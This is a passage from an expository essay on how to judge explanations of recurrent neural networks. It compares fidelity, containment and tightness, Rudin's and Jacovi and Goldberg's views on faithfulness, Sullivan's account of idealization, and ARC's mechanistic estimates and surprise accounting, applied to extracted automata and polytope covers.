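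When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible mappings on sentences with names that were not in the training data, the success rate was low. The equivalent check for a parity network would be to fit the mapping on short strings and test it on much longer ones. Another useful control is to fit the mapping to a network with random weights. If the swaps succeed there too, or succeed more often than the network gets the task right, the mapping has probably learned the task itself. The parity experiment by He and colleagues avoids this problem because it swaps whole units without a learned mapping, but it may miss variables that the network spreads across units.

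### Containment and tightness

None of these scores suits an over-approximation, which gives a set of possible outputs instead of a single one. It should be judged instead on containment (whether the set includes every output the network can produce) and tightness (how little else the set includes).

Containment has to be proved, because sampling can only refute it. If the network's output falls outside the set on one input in 10,000, then 1,000 random samples will miss the problem about 90 percent of the time. Sampling is still worth doing after a proof, since a single output outside the set reveals a mistake in the proof or in the software that produced it.

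Containment is uninformative without tightness, because the set of all possible outputs contains the outputs of every network. The always-reject rule has a similar flaw, since it scores well without describing the network. Unlike containment, tightness is a matter of degree, so researchers can measure it and use it to compare methods.

For one exact input and starting state, a network without randomness has one output, so the whole width of the set at that input is slack. When the input can vary, the true range of outputs also has some width, which is usually unknown. Sampling gives a range that the true range must contain. If a proof bounds the output between 0 and 1 and sampled outputs range from 0.2 to 0.9, the bounds are loose by at most 0.2 at the bottom and 0.1 at the top.

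How tight a bound must be depends on the property being verified. Ryou and colleagues demonstrated their verifier on a two-unit LSTM, where the final bound was still loose by about 0.09 but tight enough to prove the property.

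## When a simplified description counts as an explanation

A description can do well on tests of agreement without everyone accepting it as an explanation. Glunt and colleagues, for example, computed a cover of 681 polytopes for one step of a five-unit LSTM. The cover provably contains the network's output, but it is a lot to read. A hypothetical but typical automaton with five states and two symbols is easy to read, but it disagrees with its network on 1 percent of random test strings.

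### Rudin's case for replacing the network

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on approximate explanations for decisions about matters such as parole or medical care. A description that matched a model everywhere could replace it, so if people still need the model, the description must be wrong somewhere. An explanation with 90 percent fidelity is wrong for one input in ten, and a user who can't tell which inputs those are can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

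Rudin also objects to descriptions that get the right outputs from the wrong features. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race could imitate COMPAS fairly well even if COMPAS doesn't use race. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions". The term also fits many extracted automata and phrase lists, because their makers tested only the outputs.

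Rudin's alternative is to train a model that people can read in the first place, by minimizing

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule must correct at least 1 percent of the training cases to be included. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require organizations to report how accurate the interpretable models are.

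The argument that explanations must be wrong proves less than it seems to. An exact description makes a network unnecessary for producing answers, but people may still have questions about the network, for instance because it is already in use. The parity automaton helps explain the hand-built parity network because it matches that network on every bit string. Rudin replies that a model with a fully faithful explanation was interpretable all along. That seems fair for a network with two ReLU units, but it is unconvincing for a GRU with 200 units, which looks like any other GRU until someone extracts the right automaton.

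Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, also object that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Researchers had described attention weights, which show how much a language model draws on each word, as interpretable by design, but later work cast doubt on that. The objection matters little for a three-rule list, because the rules are the whole computation. It matters more for models that are only partly readable. An almost-linear network with ten ReLUs has an exact formula in every region, but a person would still have to make sense of the 45 regions it visits.

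### Faithful enough for what?

Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that approximations go wrong somewhere. They think this makes a strict standard of faithfulness useless, because every method fails it and researchers can keep publishing counterexamples forever. They would rather determine when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful. Researchers could do this by grading a method separately for each model and task, or for different parts of the input space.

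Grading by input also answers Rudin's 90 percent argument. If all of a description's errors were on strings longer than 200 symbols, a user could rely on it for shorter ones. An overall fidelity score doesn't show where the errors occur.

The word "sufficiently" is the weak point, because Jacovi and Goldberg give no threshold and leave the formal definition to future work. Researchers could therefore declare their own method good enough. The obvious remedy is to specify what an explanation will be used for before judging whether it is faithful enough. Our 99 percent automaton is adequate for estimating how often the network accepts a random string, because the estimate can't be off by more than one percentage point on the strings tested. But it may be inadequate for checking whether a shopping site's network ever accepts an invalid order. If the network does so once in 1,000 sequences, the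 automaton could miss every one of those errors without its fidelity falling below 99 percent.

Jacovi and Goldberg also set out assumptions behind the usual tests of faithfulness, without defending them. The "model assumption" is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Fidelity measures faithfulness only if this is true. The 30 parity networks of He and colleagues count against it, since they needed different numbers of units to represent the parity. In ten of them, that number changed during training while the accuracy stayed the same.

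The "prediction assumption" is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it gives them similar outputs, so a faithful explanation shouldn't change much between them. The formulas for exact linear regions can violate this. In the parity network, where $s = p + x$, the output is 0.99 both at $s = 0.99$ and at $s = 1.01$. The formula is $p + x$ at the first point and $2 - p - x$ at the second, so both coefficients change sign. A test based on this assumption would classify the formulas as unfaithful, even though the network computes exactly these formulas.

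Their guideline against using the task's correct answers to test faithfulness is easier to accept, because a description should also reproduce the network's mistakes.

### Which falsehoods are harmless

Scientists often explain things with false models. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted, and it still explains why a balloon changes size with altitude. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts this law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute responsible for the model later removed the simplification.

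Sullivan uses Michael Strevens's account of idealization to separate the two cases. A good idealization keeps the factors that make a difference to the result and distorts only those that don't. At low pressure and high temperature, interactions between particles hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists can check this by adding correction terms to the ideal gas law and seeing that they become negligible. At high pressure the terms are not negligible, and a different law is needed. The nitrogen model, by contrast, was supposed to measure how far pollution spreads, so it couldn't treat that as a factor that makes no difference.

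Something similar happens if we take the earlier LSTM counter with a forget gate of 0.9999 and describe it as perfect, as if the gate were 1. This ignores the drift after $n$ a's and $n$ b's, which grows with the square of $n$:

| $n$ | Drift in the count |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 6.4 |

The inaccuracy is harmless for sequences of length 10 but could change the answer at length 256. An idealized description of a recurrent network therefore needs a stated range of sequence lengths, much as the ideal gas law needs a stated range of pressures.

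According to Sullivan, Fleisher argued in 2022 that feature importance methods, such as SHAP and LIME, idealize in this way. On that view, they can be false in detail and still give some understanding. But ProPublica's model would still fail, because whether COMPAS used race was the point in dispute. Sullivan also concludes that the leading feature importance and counterfactual methods often fail as idealizations, although that analysis did not cover automata or polytopes.

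It seems we must already understand the network to know which details make no difference, which is circular. Physicists can derive the gas law from a more detailed theory, but nobody derives an extracted automaton that way. Experiments partly avoid this problem. For example, we can set the LSTM's forget gate to exactly 1 and run it again to see whether any answers change. This requires no theory of how the network counts, but the result covers only the strings we try.

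### Explanation as an estimate

ARC makes the much more specific proposal that explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss or accuracy, deduced from the weights. These estimates vary widely in quality. If a network chooses among ten positions and is right 95.3 percent of the time, 10 percent already counts as a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, but a very poor one.

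ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses the word "mechanistic" in a strict sense. Suppose we have a rough argument that a function of $n$ bits has an average output of 0, and then find that it returns 1 on a hundred inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic method has to give $100/2^n$, because it can't yet assume that the other inputs behave the same way. Even if the function always returns 1, the method may give an average of 1 only after someone supplies an explanation of why.

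ARC judges the estimates in two ways. The simpler one compares their error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computing. If the true average is $\mu$ and the variance is $\sigma^2$, then averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. ARC conjectures that, with a suitable explanation to work from, a mechanistic estimate $G$ can always achieve

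$$(G - \mu)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\sigma^2$$

in about the time those runs would take. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second, randomly chosen input and requiring estimates that are accurate on average over that input's values. An explanation of limited length can't list the answer for every value.

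Deduction that uses structure can take far less computation than sampling, so matching sampling is a less modest goal than it may sound. Suppose a disaster requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows about this structure can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the results. Without that knowledge, they would need around $10^{18}$ samples to see the disaster at all.

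### Surprise accounting

ARC's other measure, total surprise, is in bits. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines it as the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once we have the explanation. The first part counts the surprise of every check that happened to succeed, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance.

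Its example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
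| Also, each AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so noticing it already helps a lot in predicting the output. On its own, the pattern of NOT gates hardly helps enough to justify including it. Combined with the last observation, however, it implies that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the OR of the two halves is always true.

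ARC applies the same bookkeeping to its 10-weight network, whose six regions we met earlier:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four recurrent weights is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one unit on | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in $2^{11}$ in each of the other two regions | 22 |
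| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after that, because the resulting estimate is nearly exact.

The 4 bits in the middle seem to be counted twice. When $x_0$ is positive and only the first unit is on, the deciding quantity is $u(px_0 - x_1)$, so the coefficient of $x_0$ is smaller because $p$ is below 1. The first row already includes the bits for that fact. The other three comparisons follow in the same way, so about 36 bits should be enough.

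ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select it. Nobody has measured that number for this network. ARC says only that 40 bits "plausibly matches" it, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two regions nearly equal. The only firm limit is the size of the weights, which is 320 bits at 32 bits per weight. It is therefore reasonable to call the network fully understood, but this is partly a judgement.

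The 32-weight network is a less clear case, because ARC is still unsure whether its explanation is short enough to count as full understanding. ARC's method roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. To check that the estimate wasn't close by luck, ARC added noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over the altered networks.

At 32 bits each, the network's 432 weights hold 13,824 bits, so a separate check for each of up to $4 \times 10^{31}$ regions could not pass this test. The description in terms of running maxima is far shorter, but without an accuracy estimate it does not explain the network by ARC's standard, however convincing the account of those five units is.

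### Attempts on the 432-weight network

ARC has challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, and 1,000 runs would typically give the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. A successful method would need to match that precision with about three million multiplications. ARC says it would consider such a method a major research breakthrough.

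The most detailed public attempt seems to be by Martin Keane, the reader who described the hidden state as a spiral. In Keane's linear maps for pairs of positions, three directions account for 94 to 98 percent of the variance in the scores when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87 to 93 percent when it comes second. This is a real simplification, but it doesn't estimate accuracy on full sequences, and Keane wasn't sure it followed the brief. No solution seems to have appeared since.

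ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which ARC published in May 2026, tests a new method on feedforward networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer. The method sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run because ARC hadn't optimized the code. It starts by treating the units' values as Gaussian, then tracks the simplest deviations from that. Training can make more complicated deviations important, so the method doesn't carry over directly to trained networks.

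*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, the paper behind that post, conjectures that mechanistic methods can match any estimation procedure if they also have a record of how training produced the weights. ARC's public contest with AIcrowd, a machine-learning competition platform, also starts with random networks, and its announcement describes methods for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

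ARC accepts that its explanations may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. It expects them to be written in a formal language, with an algorithm to read them. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for one explanation of roughly a trillion parameters that can answer typical questions about the network, according to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC finds this acceptable because it wants to detect rare and dangerous behaviour, and an algorithm can do that without a human reader. ARC thinks finding an explanation should take about as much computation as training the network, but it hasn't shown how to do this for trained networks in general.

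### The trade between size and exactness

ARC illustrates the trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound with a small transformer that picks the largest number in a list. A proof that checks every input gives the exact accuracy but is very long, while a proof that the accuracy is at least 0 percent takes one line. Proofs that use the network's structure fall between these two. The shorter ones give looser bounds because they have to allow for how the parts they leave out could interact in the worst case.

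The polytope and plane methods have the same difficulty. ARC thinks this difficulty makes provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. It proposes assuming that the neglected parts have no special structure until someone finds some. People already reason this way when they expect a tenth of π's digits to be 0s, although nobody has proved it. ARC's estimates of the transformer's accuracy came much closer to the true value than the proven bounds did, but the estimates could be wrong.

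We can measure both an automaton's size and its errors in bits. Suppose a network answers yes or no to 1,000 strings, so its answers take 1,000 bits to write down. Our five-state automaton takes 28 bits, with about 2.3 for each of its ten transitions and one for each state to mark it as accepting or rejecting. At 99 percent fidelity, correcting its errors takes another 81 bits. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata with up to 155 states, and one that large would take about 2,400 bits with two symbols. Even if it made no errors, it would be a worse summary of the 1,000 strings than the small automaton with its list of exceptions. It would become the better summary beyond about 29,500 strings.

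So which automaton is better depends on how much behaviour it has to cover. In Rudin's formula the user sets the penalty for an extra rule by choosing $\lambda$, whereas here the number of strings determines it. This calculation only measures how compactly an automaton summarizes the answers, but surprise accounting also requires an explanation of how the behaviour follows from the weights.

### Can people use these descriptions?

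Jacovi and Goldberg mention a direct test called forward simulation, in which people see an input and the explanation, but not the network, and try to predict the network's output. This would suit automata well. Anyone can trace a string through a five-state automaton by hand, and if they make no mistakes they will predict the network's answer 99 percent of the time. With 155 states, tracing would be slow and error-prone. Rudin cites the old estimate that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two, and 681 polytopes are far more than that.

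An explanation can help users perform better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

There is also evidence that people trust explanations too readily. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2019 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts put too much trust in explanations that had no guarantee of faithfulness. The study didn't involve automata or polytopes, but a tidy five-state diagram could easily have the same effect.

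### Four verdicts on the two examples

Neither example comes from the four positions themselves, so the verdicts in this table extend their arguments.

| Position | 681-polytope cover | Five-state automaton with 99% fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin | Never wrong, but unreadable | Wrong too often to explain the network, but might replace it |
| Jacovi and Goldberg | Good enough to bound one step from one memory | Good enough for average behaviour, not for rare errors |
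| Sullivan | Doesn't pick out what matters | An explanation if its errors come from details that don't matter |
| ARC | Deduced from the weights, but gives no estimate of the loss | Not deduced from the weights, so not an explanation yet |

The cover is an odd case for Rudin, whose argument assumes that a description gives one output for each input. A set that contains the true output can leave out detail without being wrong anywhere. Rudin would presumably still ask why anyone needs the LSTM. Its job is to predict a sine wave that repeats every 200 steps, and a wave without noise follows a very short rule:

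$$x_{t+1} \approx 1.999\,x_t - x_{t-1}$$

The noise in the training data would call for averaging over more past values, but the result could still be a single linear formula.

The cover's size makes it hard to learn from. The LSTM has about 140 weights and biases, not counting its output layer, while the hybrid zonotope has more than 13,000 factors and 4,615 equations. It treats every small bend in every gate alike, so it can't show which bends matter to the prediction. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the next output could exceed a safety limit, provided the cover is tight enough.

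Whether the automaton is a good idealization depends on the 1 percent of strings on which it disagrees with the network. The rule that rejects every string had 99.9 percent fidelity to a network that accepts only strings of 1s, but it is a bad idealization because it ignores the one thing that affects that network's answer, which is whether the string contains a 0. An automaton that tracks the right states and fails only when a counter drifts on very long strings could be a good idealization, even with lower fidelity. Swapping hidden states between runs would help distinguish these cases, but a higher fidelity score on the same random strings would not.

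ARC would want an argument from the weights that the hidden states move as the automaton's table requires, and an estimate of how often they don't. Successful swaps would not be enough, because they too are observations of the network running. The argument takes a few lines for the hand-built parity network, but for a trained LSTM with an extracted automaton, it would mean deriving the 1 percent figure from the weights.
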